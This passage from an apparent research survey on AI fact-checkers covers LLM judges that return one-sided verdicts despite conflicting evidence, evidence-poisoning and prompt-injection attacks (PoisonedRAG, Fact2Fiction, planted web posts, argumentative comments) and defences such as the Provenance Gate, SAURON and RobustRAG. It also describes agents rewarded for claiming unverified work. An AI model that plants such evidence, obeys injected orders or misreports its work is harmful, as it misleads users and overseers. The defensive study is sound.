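| 2024 winner | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| 2024 average | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2025 winner | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 2025 average | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Entries in 2025 had to run open-weight models on a single graphics processor, averaging no more than a minute per claim, and the organisers measured evidence differently, so that year's lower scores don't show that the technology got worse. Only 1.7% of the 1,000 test claims were labelled conflicting, so the winner's 0.06 corresponds to one claim out of 17.

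The two labels were so rare that teams also had little reason to use them. Together, the labels made up 5.9% of the 2025 claims, so a system that never returned either could still score up to 94.1%. One team in 2024 blocked both labels because its model chose them too often. The scores therefore partly reflect the competition's incentives.

They also mix failed searches with failed judgements. In a separate review, the organisers asked people, mostly members of the competing teams, to rate the evidence that systems had retrieved and give their own verdicts. Those verdicts help to separate, roughly, the two kinds of failure. In 2024, when the reviewer found the evidence conflicting, the system agreed 36% of the time and chose a side 61% of the time. When the reviewer found it insufficient, the figures were 22% and 72%. In 2025, systems chose a side in 88% of the conflicting cases and 70% of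 the insufficient ones. The samples were small, but they suggest that better search alone would not have fixed most of these errors.

### Cherry-pick Override

Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, removes search from the test. A cherry-pick override occurs when a judge has both supporting and refuting evidence and could return "conflicting", but returns "supported" or "refuted" instead.

The main test used 285 AVeriTeC claims with the annotators' own evidence. Of these, 150 were labelled conflicting, 35 insufficient, 50 supported and 50 refuted. The instructions strongly favoured the conflicting label. They listed four situations that call for it, told the judge not to reduce such cases to "refuted", and gave three worked examples, all labelled "conflicting".

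A panel of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini) decided by majority vote, and four newer models judged the claims individually. The table shows how often each chose a side when the label called for neither:

| Judge | AVeriTeC, conflicting | AVeriTeC, insufficient | VitaminC-Mixed, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel of three | 18.7% | 17.1% | 30.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.3% | 8.6% | 38.0% |
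| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 38.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 48.0% | 28.6% | 24.0% |
| Mistral Small 4 | 21.3% | 20.0% | 36.0% |

The judges also chose a side on many claims with insufficient evidence, not only on those with conflicting evidence. Mistral's low rate of choosing a side when the evidence conflicted overstates its ability to detect conflict, because it also labelled 18% of the one-sided claims conflicting.

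Xu built the 100 conflicting cases in VitaminC-Mixed artificially, by joining two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, one supporting the claim and one refuting it. Many of these conflicts may just be updates, like the revised sales total for the Toyota Prius, and a judge can reasonably go with the later version. Xu didn't measure how many are updates, so the AVeriTeC results are stronger evidence.

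One claim in AVeriTeC is that face masks cause hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen in the body. The evidence refutes this for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel answered "refuted" with an average confidence of 0.96. Many doctors would probably accept that verdict, since the claim is about masks in general. It is open to criticism because the panel's instructions required "conflicting" when the evidence points both ways.

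Majority voting caused some of the panel's errors. Xu could reconstruct all three votes for 27 of the 28 conflicting claims on which the panel chose a side. In 14, all three models voted for that side, and in the other 13, the majority outvoted a model that had chosen neither side. One of those 13 claims was that waving the British flag will lead to arrest for breach of the peace. Two models refuted it based on the general rule, and the third returned "conflicting" because of special circumstances in Northern Ireland.

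### Recognising a conflict without reporting it

A judge might choose a side because it didn't notice the evidence for the other. To test this, Xu opened a new session with each of the four newer models and supplied the claim and the evidence, without mentioning verdicts or the model's earlier answer. Xu asked whether the evidence contained both substantial support and substantial refutation, and asked for a quoted passage for each.

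When asked directly whether the evidence included both sides, GPT-5.6 Terra said yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had chosen one side, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. They rarely said yes for one-sided claims that they had judged correctly (7.5% and 11.6%, respectively), so they weren't simply finding conflict everywhere.

The result doesn't extend to the other two models. Xu had decided beforehand to count the question as a valid test only if a model said "yes" to at least 70% of the claims it had labelled conflicting. gpt-oss-120b said "yes" to 56% and Mistral Small 4 to 54%.

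The question also points the model to something it might not have considered when it gave its verdict. A second experiment partly answers this objection. The judge first listed the evidence for and against the claim, then used the list to give a verdict. GPT-5.6 Terra still chose a side on 27 claims with conflicting evidence, and in 18 of them its own list included evidence for the other side. Claude Sonnet 5 chose a side on 33, and its list included evidence for the other side in 23.

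### Remedies that left errors behind

Xu tried several remedies on the panel. Each one reduced the number of one-sided verdicts on the 150 conflicting claims, but most also reduced the number of correct verdicts on the 100 claims that really were supported or refuted:

| Setup | Chose a side on conflicting claims | Correct on supported and refuted claims |
|---|---|---|
| No "conflicting" label available | 88.7% | 95% |
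| Label available, majority vote | 18.7% | 78% |
| "Conflicting" if any judge votes for it | 10.0% | 67% |
| Choose a side only at 0.90 confidence or above | 10.7% | 65% |
| Separate model checks each part of the claim for conflict | 10.0% | 65% |
| Confidence rule and separate check together | 6.0% | 56% |

Adding the label made by far the largest difference. Compared with the majority vote, the strictest setup avoided 19 one-sided verdicts on conflicting claims but lost 22 correct verdicts on the other claims. This may be worthwhile if a person reviews the cases where the system withholds a verdict.

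A confidence threshold works poorly because the panel was almost as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. Its confidence averaged 0.90 on the conflicting claims where it chose a side and 0.93 on its correct one-sided verdicts.

The four newer models made far fewer errors with detailed instructions. When Xu gave them only a short description of each label, they chose a side on 59% to 64% of conflicting claims, compared with 21% to 48% under the detailed instructions. All four also mislabelled fewer one-sided claims as conflicting when given the detailed version. An operator who only adds "conflicting" to a list of permitted verdicts can therefore expect a higher error rate than the headline figures.

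Making the judge list the evidence first had mixed results. GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 29% to 18%, but its false "conflicting" verdicts rose from 9% to 20%. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate fell from 48% to 39% with no such increase. Mistral Small 4 didn't improve.

### Unconfirmed labels

All these rates depend on AVeriTeC's labels, and nobody has independently confirmed the "conflicting" labels. The dataset's annotators agreed reasonably well overall, but their published agreement figure covers all four labels together. Xu planned an independent review but completed only a trial round, in which two people applied the same written rules to 20 claims. One thought three claims should keep the "conflicting" verdict, and the other thought two different claims should.

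Xu concludes that the paper reports "no human-confirmed prevalence", so nobody knows how many of the one-sided verdicts a careful reader would also call wrong. The finding that judges can quote evidence on both sides and then return a one-sided verdict depends less on the labels. But a person can also see evidence on both sides and decide that one side is much stronger. The dispute is partly about how much contrary evidence makes a claim "conflicting", and an operator has to decide that before measuring a checker against the label.

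The rates for open models also depend on which service hosts them. Xu gave gpt-oss-120b the same instructions and claims through two hosting services, and 22% of the verdicts differed.

### Packets with no visible flaw

In all of these tests, the flaw is visible in the packet. When Atanasova and colleagues delete a date that the claim depends on, a reader can find the gap by comparing the claim with the remaining text. In Xu's test, the packet includes evidence for both sides. Such tests help catch failed searches and careless callers, which leave gaps and contradictions that a checker can find.

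A caller who selects evidence to obtain a particular verdict has no reason to leave an obvious gap or a conflict in it. If the caller removes the 2018 increase from the packet on American emissions, the two remaining figures are still genuine and show a fall of about 12%, and nothing in the packet contradicts them. The packet would also be sufficient by Joren and colleagues' definition, because it supports a plausible answer. A checker that passed every test in this section should return "supported". Whether the missing figure should count against the caller depends on what the reader knows about the evidence the caller held, as in the disclosure games of the previous section.

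A checker that is good at spotting conflict can even help such a caller. Many checkers return a written rationale or the passages behind a verdict, and either would show that the 2018 figure is the problem. The caller can then delete that figure and submit the claim again.

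## False documents and embedded instructions

A caller who only selects documents is limited to those that exist. If none of the ten drug trials had come out positive, the caller would have no favourable report to send. This limit does not apply to *poisoned evidence*, which is documents that somebody has written or altered to push a checker towards a wrong verdict.

### How false material reaches the packet

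The simplest way to deceive a checker is to forge a document and send it with the claim. Google's and Microsoft's checkers accept whatever text the caller supplies, so they don't prevent this. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) cites two industry reports of such attacks on Jev, a commercial model that makes automated decisions. One attack inserted a counterfeit policy into the model's input, and the other inserted a fabricated audit opinion.

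An outsider can also plant passages in a collection that the checker searches, even if the caller is honest. The best-known early attack of this kind is PoisonedRAG. According to *FACT2FICTION* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), it could reliably lead a question-answering system to an answer the attacker chose by adding a small number of invented passages to a large collection. For the attack to work, the search has to retrieve a planted passage, and the passage then has to lead the model to the attacker's answer.

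Early attack success rates overstated the danger to real systems. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, note that researchers often tested attacks on very short documents and assumed that users would ask exactly the question the attacker had prepared for. Real systems cut documents into pieces, which can split a false passage in two, and even slight rewording of the question could halve an attack's success. Their attack, trained to withstand both problems, was up to 1.68 times as effective as earlier ones at producing wrong answers. A caller who forges a document avoids most of these problems, because the same person writes the claim and supplies the passage.

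The third route is to publish pages on the open web and wait for a search to retrieve them. Companies sell a legal version of this as generative engine optimisation (GEO), which means getting a client's material into AI-generated answers. Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) measured how open the route is in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*. They collected 17,211 citations from ten AI search services and found that each service's 20 most-cited sites supplied between 20.5% and 70.8% of its citations. They also tested 22 publishing platforms connected with frequently cited sites. On 15 of them, a newcomer could open an account and post with little or moderate difficulty.

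The researchers then posted articles about an invented concept, and eight of the ten services cited them within seven days. The choice of site mattered more than the number of posts. One article on a frequently cited platform had more effect than over 20 posts on less-cited ones, and 40 posts on a self-hosted WordPress site produced no citation within a week. A GEO vendor placed 13 posts about another invented topic for $14, and one service cited the vendor's material within an hour.

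That single purchase doesn't show how often vendors succeed. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, notes that four English-language tools picked up the main concept but that other topics mostly weren't picked up. Liu and colleagues don't claim that anyone can reliably control the answers this way.

An invented concept is also an easy target, because no genuine page about it exists. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) studies such gaps using made-up terms and false details about recent events, such as the claim that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. An attacker would first spread the idea at the event or on social media so that people search for it. A dishonest caller wouldn't need that step, because they write the claim and can use a term that appears only on the planted pages.

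Subjects with plenty of honest coverage appear to be harder to poison. NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard put 30 questions based on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a Kyiv monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that every chatbot caught this falsehood. Huo (2026) reports in *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* that the chatbots mostly debunked the false claims, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

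### A disease, a hot-dog championship and an oil company

In early 2024, Osmanovic Thunström of the Swedish research organisation Chalmers Industriteknik began an experiment with an invented disease called bixonimania. According to Smithsonian Magazine, the team published two blog posts and two papers on a preprint server, which hosts research before peer review. The papers' lead author was given a name that translates as "lying loser". In an interview for Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, Osmanovic Thunström said that the author needed a fake university because universities rank highly as sources, and that the story had to appear in several places to seem credible.

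The papers also mentioned *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons* as warnings to readers. Even so, Futurism reports that Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini and Perplexity treated the disease as real. ChatGPT said it was probably made up, then described it as real a few days later.

*'Bixonimania' Is a Fake Disease* reports that three researchers in India then cited the preprints in an article in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, which later retracted it. Before the retraction, a checker given both the article and the preprints would have found that they agreed, but the article had taken the disease from the preprints. Checkers that compare sources therefore have to ask whether the sources are independent. Some of the chatbots may also have learned about bixonimania in training. If so, their parametric knowledge contained the same error and couldn't have exposed it.

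A BBC journalist got a false story into AI answers much faster. In an article partly reprinted by the Namibian Sun, the journalist describes publishing a ranking of technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, with the journalist in first place. The ranking cited a nonexistent 2026 championship in South Dakota. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and the AI summaries in Google Search were repeating it. Anthropic's Claude didn't present the ranking as fact, and the other chatbots sometimes noted that it might be a joke.

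Both of those hoaxes were deliberate tests. Elliott (2026), in *How Google and AI Nearly Made a Seasoned Reporter Spiral*, describes a case that arose during an ordinary investigation. ProPublica's reporters had concluded that a Texas businessman was struggling to fund a single oil refinery. They then found a website for another company he had incorporated, which advertised more than 850 employees and oil storage at six hubs around the world. The website was fictional, although the company did exist on paper. Elliott calls the episode a feedback loop between the website and unreliable answers from Google.

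The reporters were suspicious because they had spent weeks on lawsuits, property records and company filings. A checker that received only the website would have had no reason to doubt the claim that the company employed 850 people. If the website was the company's own, as it appeared to be, a digital signature would have confirmed where the page came from, but not that the claim was true.

### Inventing, altering, ordering and arguing

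False material can affect a verdict in several ways. Suppose a packet contains all ten drug reports, three positive and seven negative, so that under the earlier assumptions the drug has a 4% chance of working. Somebody who wants the verdict "supported" could do any of the following:

- invent a report of an eleventh trial that nobody ran
- alter a genuine negative report so that it gives a positive result, leaving its style and apparent source unchanged
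- insert text that orders the checker to return "supported", which security researchers call prompt injection
- add a comment that contains no new fact but argues that a drug "works" if it helps in some trials

If the checker treats every report as genuine, changing a negative report to a positive one raises the probability that the drug works more than inventing a positive report does. Inventing a positive report multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. A genuine negative report multiplies them by 0.3/0.8 = 0.375, so changing it to a positive one removes that reduction as well and multiplies the odds by 3.5/0.375, or about 9.3.

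| False reports | Chance that the drug works, if invented and added | Chance, if altered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 4% |
| 1 | 14% | 29% |
| 2 | 35% | 80% |
| 3 | 66% | 97% |

Altering reports also leaves their number at ten. A checker that knew how many trials researchers had run would notice an eleventh report, but it couldn't detect an altered one by counting.

### GPE: replacing one, two or three documents

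Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GPE*, measured how much damage false documents do. They used 638 claims about politics, celebrities, science, medicine, history and everyday knowledge, with labels verified by people. The checker received three documents for each claim, and the researchers replaced none, one, two or all three with false ones while keeping the claim and its correct label the same.

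Checkers chose from six labels: true, mostly true, half true, mostly false, false and uncertain. A verdict counted only if it matched the correct label exactly, which is why even the best checker scored just 53.9% on genuine documents. Many of the wrong verdicts were close to the correct label. GPT-5.4, asked directly for a verdict in a single request, scored 50.2% on exact matches but 77.2 out of 100 on a scale that gives partial credit for nearby labels.

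The researchers invented passages in two ways. One set imitated FakeGPT, earlier work on fluent, machine-written misinformation, and the other imitated PoisonedRAG by arguing for a label opposed to the correct one. A third set consisted of genuine documents with altered names, quantities, dates or causes. The fourth contained orders, presented as if they came from an official document. The table shows the percentage of exact verdicts from GPT-5.4 judging directly:

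| False material | None replaced | One | Two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, FakeGPT style | 50.2 | 46.2 | 26.3 | 4.2 |
| Invented, PoisonedRAG style | 50.2 | 37.9 | 29.9 | 8.9 |
| Altered documents | 50.2 | 38.7 | 33.2 | 18.2 |
| Orders to the checker | 50.2 | 40.9 | 7.5 | 1.9 |

A single altered document lowered the score by 11.5 points even though two genuine ones remained. The researchers never removed a document without replacing it, so part of that drop may come from the missing genuine document rather than the false one.

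They also tested three more elaborate methods. RAFTS writes arguments for and against the claim before judging it. SAFE splits the claim into separate facts and checks each one. STEEL assesses the evidence in stages and keeps the final decision separate from the raw documents. Each method ran on GPT-5.4 and on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with these results when all three documents were false:

| Checker | All genuine | Invented, FakeGPT style | Invented, PoisonedRAG style | Altered | Orders |
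|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, direct | 50.2 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.4, RAFTS | 51.7 | 15.4 | 13.5 | 9.1 | 14.6 |
| GPT-5.4, SAFE | 49.2 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4, STEEL | 53.9 | 13.8 | 8.2 | 6.3 | 42.8 |
| DeepSeek, direct | 52.7 | 11.6 | 14.7 | 8.8 | 1.9 |
| DeepSeek, RAFTS | 49.8 | 21.6 | 23.4 | 12.2 | 21.9 |
| DeepSeek, SAFE | 46.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| DeepSeek, STEEL | 52.5 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 9.4 | 29.2 |
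| Average | 50.8 | 11.6 | 12.2 | 9.2 | 14.6 |

On average, altered documents did the most harm and orders the least, but the average for orders depends heavily on STEEL. Without STEEL's two rows, orders are the most harmful, with an average accuracy of 7.5% compared with 9.7% for altered documents. When an operator simply asks a model for a verdict, orders were the most harmful of the four on both models.

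The likely reason is that a checker that follows an embedded instruction returns the wrong label the attacker chose, while an altered document may still contain enough correct facts for the checker to reach the right label.

Accuracy stayed above zero even when all three documents were false. Wang, Zhang and colleagues give three reasons: the models retained some of the facts from training, they rejected some passages that didn't make sense, and the attacks didn't always change every relevant part of a document. The experiment had no run without documents, so we can't tell how much of the remaining accuracy came from training. Most of the checkers were right less than 15% of the time, so knowledge from training is a weak safeguard when every document is false.

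### Why no method won throughout

Each method protects against a particular weakness. STEEL can recognise text that reads like an instruction and keep it out of the final decision. When two of the three documents contained instructions, it still scored 53.3% on GPT-5.4, about the same as with genuine documents. But an altered document contains no instruction to recognise, and the same checker's score fell to 6.3% when all three documents were altered.

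SAFE's separate checks don't help if the documents are false, because each check reads the same documents. On genuine evidence with DeepSeek, SAFE was also less accurate than direct judging and used about four times as many tokens per correct verdict.

RAFTS was the most accurate method against altered documents on DeepSeek when all three were false, but on GPT-5.4 its accuracy fell from 51.7% to 9.2% when only one was false. Its partial-credit score fell less, from 82.5 to 61.4, which suggests that many verdicts moved towards the middle of the scale. A method that argues both sides may tend to answer "half true" when one document disagrees with the other two.

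The most accurate method also changed with the number of false documents. On DeepSeek, direct judging was the most accurate when one document was altered (39.2%), but RAFTS was the most accurate when all three were. Each setup ran only once, and with 638 claims a difference of two or three points could easily be chance, though the larger reversals are harder to explain that way. An operator therefore can't infer how a checker will handle poisoned evidence from its score on unaltered evidence or from its resistance to one kind of attack.

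### Fact2Fiction and the sub-questions

Many fact-checkers split a claim into sub-questions and search for evidence on each, which protects them against crude poisoning. He et al. give the example of a claim that the actor Sean Connery wrote a letter refusing to appear in an Apple commercial. A planted passage might state that his friends confirm the letter. But one sub-question is what kind of source first published the story, and searching for the answer leads to Scoopertino, a satirical website about Apple. That search is unlikely to retrieve the planted passage, which doesn't address the question.

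The same design gives a better-prepared attacker more targets. Each sub-question has its own search and partial answer, and the attacker can prepare false evidence for each. The attacker can also make the false answers consistent, so that they appear to confirm one another.

An attacker can learn from the checker's written justification which sub-questions matter most. One claim in the study is that New Zealand's new Food Bill bans gardening. A checker refuted it, explaining that the bill leaves people free to grow their own food. An attacker who reads that explanation knows to contradict this point and can ignore a sub-question about public reaction to the bill.

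Fact2Fiction, the attack that He and colleagues built, combines these ideas. They tested it on two systems that split claims, DEFAME and InFact, and on a simple one that searches only for the whole claim. The claims came from AVeriTeC, and the researchers used only those that a system had judged correctly before the attack. Each claim had its own collection of about 823 passages on average. The researchers added false passages equal to between 1% and 8% of that number, and counted how often the verdict flipped from "supported" to "refuted" or the reverse:

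| System | PoisonedRAG, 1% added | Fact2Fiction, 1% added | PoisonedRAG, 8% added | Fact2Fiction, 8% added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 42.4% | 43.4% | 57.4% | 65.7% |
| DEFAME | 33.5% | 42.4% | 42.4% | 63.6% |
| InFact | 35.8% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 59.9% |

On the two systems that split claims, Fact2Fiction's success rate was 8.9 to 21.2 percentage points higher than PoisonedRAG's, depending on the system and the amount of false material. With 8% false material added, splitting claims lowered PoisonedRAG's success rate by 12 to 15 points compared with the simple system, but lowered Fact2Fiction's by only 2 to 6. The tailored attack therefore removed most of the protection that the sub-questions had offered, though they didn't make these systems much easier to fool than the simple one.

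A small share of a collection can also become a large share of the packet. When Fact2Fiction added false passages equal to 8% of the collection, they made up 95.1% of the evidence that DEFAME retrieved. At 1%, or about eight passages per claim, they made up 64.8%. PoisonedRAG's passages made up slightly more at that level, 65.6%, but flipped fewer verdicts, so Fact2Fiction's advantage there came from the content of its passages.

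Justifications helped the attacker most when there were few false passages to distribute. On InFact with 1% added, spreading the passages evenly across the sub-questions instead of concentrating them on the important ones cut the success rate from 46.0% to 33.6%. With 8% added, the difference was only three points. Hiding justifications would therefore make a small attack harder, but it would do little against a large one and would leave readers unable to check a verdict.

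Filtering out passages that were unusually similar to one another was the most effective defence tested. It reduced Fact2Fiction's success rate on DEFAME from 42.4% to 26.0%, and PoisonedRAG's from 33.5% to 10.0%. Rewording the claim before checking it made less difference. The main tests used GPT-4o-mini for both the attack and the checkers, so the exact rates don't carry over to current models, but GPE's results with GPT-5.4 suggest that the underlying weakness remains.

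### Comments that change a decision without adding a fact

A document can mislead a checker without containing a false statement. Wang, Chi and Jiang studied comments that only argue about facts already in the record. They mainly tested these comments on Jev, which reads a case and returns a probability, a choice or a score instead of written text. Earlier research had found that direct orders steered only 1.8% of Jev's decisions to the outcome the attacker wanted.

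In one example, Jev correctly rates a sarcastic film review as negative. The review recommends the film for "frat boys". When Jev is then given two outside comments that describe the phrase as praise, it changes its rating to neutral, although neither comment contains new information about the review.

The study defines manipulation in a way that avoids having to judge the new decision. Let F be the facts of the case and R the rule for deciding it, so that the correct decision is

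D\* = R(F)

A comment that adds no fact leaves F unchanged, and an outsider has no authority to change R, so the correct decision stays the same. If the model was right before the comment, changing its decision makes it wrong. Earlier attacks on Jev can't meet this test because most of the successful ones added new facts, which may justify a different decision.

The attacker could add up to ten comments per case. Some reinterpreted a fact or added a step of reasoning. Others argued for a different answer or proposed a different reading of the question's standard. A separate model rejected any comment that added a fact, contradicted the record, told the model what to answer or claimed official status.

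Jev had judged 216 cases correctly before the attack, and the comments changed 75 of those decisions (34.7%). An independent check confirmed that 65 of the 75 changes involved only permitted comments, which lowers the rate to 30.1%. Two people reviewed a random 30 of the successful attacks, and in no case did both find that a comment had added a fact. Five other models were more vulnerable, changing between 47% and 67% of their correct decisions. All five were small models that the researchers ran themselves, not leading general-purpose models.

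The success rate after the independent check varied widely with the type of question. It was 59.7% on long stories that call for an overall judgement, 17.6% on yes-or-no questions about a passage, and 15.5% on film reviews. Comments seem to have the most influence when the question leaves room for interpretation. For example, the claim that a drug "works" is much more open to interpretation than the claim that it beat a placebo in at least six of ten trials.

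### The Provenance Gate

Telling Jev that the comments were unverified opinions blocked only 41 of the 75 successful attacks. Other defences that kept the comments in the input but either marked them or repeated the task afterwards blocked between 31 and 43. They did worse when the attacker could adapt the comments to the defence, reducing attack success by only 24% to 38%.

Wang, Chi and Jiang therefore propose the Provenance Gate, a defence that separates the input by source instead of judging the comments. A is the record and any additions from authorised sources, and U is everything from unauthorised sources. In the notation used for checkers, the ordinary verdict is V(c, A ∪ U). The gate also obtains V(c, A) and returns that verdict. If the two differ, U must have caused the change, and the gate reports the difference.

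V(c, A) doesn't contain U, so nothing an outsider writes in U can affect the result, as long as the model gives the same answer to the same input. The gate blocked all 75 attacks on Jev, as its design guarantees. It needs at most one extra request to the model.

The gate also checks whether an authorised addition has changed the rule for deciding the case, and sends such changes to a person. On Jev, this check stopped no legitimate updates in a small test, but on the smallest of the other models it wrongly stopped 45.5% of them.

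The protection also means that a comment pointing out a genuine mistake has no effect. The researchers suggest sending such comments to an authorised reviewer, who can add the correction to the record. The gate can't correct an error that the model makes from A alone, and it doesn't protect against false text inserted into the record or a compromised authorised source.

The approach suits a system that already knows who wrote each entry, such as a support desk that records which messages came from staff and which from customers. It could also protect a fact-checker from reader comments beneath a news article. But it only works if someone other than the attacker decides which sources belong in A. If the caller fills in the author's name, as in Google's grounding service, a forged trial report can carry the name of the hospital that ran the trial, and the gate would then treat the report as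 part of the trusted record.

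## Checkers that gather and compare evidence themselves

The Provenance Gate can't help when a forged trial report arrives under a real hospital's name. A checker can avoid that forgery by ignoring the caller's copy and opening the report where the hospital keeps it. The caller then sends a claim and a *locator* ℓ, which is an address such as a file path or a record number, and the checker computes

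V(c, fetch(ℓ))

The caller no longer supplies the text that the checker reads, but a caller who chooses the locators can still point to the three favourable trials and leave out the other seven. To guard against this selection as well, the checker has to search for evidence itself.

### SAURON and the house-fund report

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes SAURON, a checker that gathers and compares evidence itself. SAURON grades AI agents, which are programs that use a language model and tools to carry out long tasks. It marks each criterion in a task's rubric as met or unmet. The evidence is in the final state (the files and stored values that the agent leaves behind) and in a log of every action the agent took and every result it received.

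In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report on savings for a house. The agent replies only that it has updated the report. The log contains 51 events, and the rubric has 30 criteria, including these:

- The stored savings goal is $20,000.
- The Amazon total in the saved report matches the account data that the agent retrieved.
- The agent consulted the Chase bank account before it reported the total.

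SAURON works through them as follows:

1. A small model groups criteria that probably need the same evidence and writes a short summary of the run. The summary guides the search but doesn't count as evidence.
2. A larger model, the investigator, searches the state and the log with queries that each return a limited amount of text.
3. The investigator proposes a claim with a locator. For the savings goal, the claim is that the stored value is $20,000 and the locator is budget.house_fund.goal.
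4. A separate verifier fetches the content at that locator from the original record. If it finds nothing there, it rejects the claim, as happens with a claim that the agent emailed the report.
5. The verifier compares exact values mechanically. It sends claims that need interpretation to a separate model call that sees only the claim and the cited content, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence the result. An example is the claim that the report blames February's overspending on one-off Amazon purchases.
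6. The investigator proposes a verdict, and SAURON accepts it only if verified claims support it. It then saves a receipt that lists those claims and their locators.

The savings goal passes, but the Amazon total fails because it is $1,147 in the report and $1,832.48 in the account data. A judge that read only the agent's reply would have had no figures to compare.

SAURON can also establish some negative claims. To confirm that the agent never used a particular tool, it checks every tool call in the log, since a search that returns no matches isn't enough. For criteria that contain words like "all" or "none", an extra model call can check whether the verified claims cover the whole set or only part of it, but by default this happens only in groups of eight or more criteria. SAURON can make these checks because it has the complete record R of the run, whereas a grounding service has only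 the packet E.

### What SAURON gained from the log

Sanayei and colleagues compared five checkers on 100 runs by a personal-assistant agent, with 2,586 criteria that people had labelled. About 30% of the criteria were unmet, and the F1 scores measure how well each checker identified them. All five used the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Checker | Evidence besides the agent's reply | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
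| SAURON | State and log | 0.96 | $298 |
| Gandalf | State | 0.92 | $388 |
| Archipelago | Changes in the state | 0.92 | $2,058 |
| Autorubric | None | 0.65 | $76 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | State and log | 0.52 | $235 |

Agent-as-a-Judge had the same access as SAURON and came last, so access to the record doesn't guarantee that a checker will use it well.

In a second test, the researchers inserted faults into recorded runs and paired each faulty run with a clean control, making 637 pairs. SAURON caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the controls. If one run in ten were faulty, about 84% of its flags would be correct at those rates, compared with 31% for the 80% checker described earlier. Real runs would probably be harder to judge, because the researchers excluded pairs in which the right verdict was unclear.

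Giving the full log to other checkers helped them less. Gandalf then caught 74% of the faults with 7% false alarms, and Autorubric caught 84% with 13%. Both did badly on "silent write failures", in which the log shows an action that never changed the stored data. On these pairs of clean and faulty runs, they flagged the clean runs more often, while SAURON made no errors.

SAURON did less well at locating real errors in 148 logs from other agents. It found 73% of the error locations that people had marked in the larger part of the test, and 43% in the part about software. It still beat the alternatives, which found at most 55% and 24%, but it cost about twice as much.

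Most of SAURON's advantage came from reading the log. In a test on 860 criteria, removing the log lowered F1 by 0.15, while removing claim verification, which accounted for 40% of the cost, lowered it by only 0.03. SAURON's own investigator proposed the claims, and it has no incentive to favor a particular verdict. The researchers didn't test claims proposed by the party under assessment, where verification would probably matter more.

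### When verdicts become training rewards

Developers increasingly use verdicts like these as rewards in reinforcement learning, which makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. A wrong verdict therefore affects later runs too. If a judge accepts "report updated" without opening the report, the agent can learn that claiming the update is enough.

In the fault test, Autorubric read only the agent's replies and flagged 68% of the clean runs but 51% of the faulty ones. If its verdicts had been used as rewards, they would have favoured the faulty runs.

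Training also puts more pressure on a checker than an ordinary test does, because the agent produces many attempts and training reinforces any that deceive the checker. Sanayei and colleagues haven't trained an agent on SAURON's verdicts, and they warn that their tests with inserted faults don't show how SAURON would perform against an agent that had learned to exploit it. The agent also writes part of the record, and what it writes could mislead the checks that rely on a model.

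Fetching a text from its source also doesn't make it true, as the Texas oil company's website shows.

### Giving each document one vote

A checker on the open web has no complete log to consult, but it can limit the influence of any single document. MiniCheck's rule doesn't do this, because one false document is enough to produce a "supported" verdict. Putting all the documents into one prompt is also risky, because an instruction in one document can change how the model treats the others.

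*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, an early defence with a mathematical guarantee. This "isolate-then-aggregate" method has the model answer the question separately from each retrieved passage, or each small group of passages, and then combines the answers. A false passage can corrupt only the answer from its own group.

For multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG takes a majority vote of the separate answers. Free text needs another method, because a vote would treat "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as different answers. One version counts how many of the answers contain each keyword, then asks the model to write a final answer from the frequent keywords.

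Suppose a checker reads nine documents separately, and seven support the claim while two refute it. An attacker then replaces r of the documents. The worst case is that all r come from the seven, which leaves a vote of

7 − r to 2 + r

Replacing two documents makes the vote 5 to 4 and leaves the verdict unchanged, but replacing three makes it 4 to 5 and flips the verdict. In general, the verdict is safe if the original lead is greater than 2r. This guarantee is the *certificate*, and it holds regardless of what the attacker writes or knows about the system, because each document has only one vote. It also works in reverse, so a checker that sees a vote of 7 to 2 and knows that at most two documents are false can conclude that the original nine would have given the same verdict.

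Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG with ten passages per question, one of which an attacker could control. With Mistral-7B on multiple-choice questions, RobustRAG was right 81% of the time without an attack and had a certificate for a correct answer 71% of the time. For short written answers to the same kind of question, the keyword version was right 71% of the time but had a certificate for a correct answer only 38% of the time. Some attacks on short-answer questions succeeded more than 90% of the time without the defence, but none succeeded more than 15% of the time with it.

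The defence made answers 1.2 to 3.7 times slower. It also lowered the quality of longer texts. With the keyword version, the model scored 64.8 out of 100 for biographies, compared with 78.4 without the defence.

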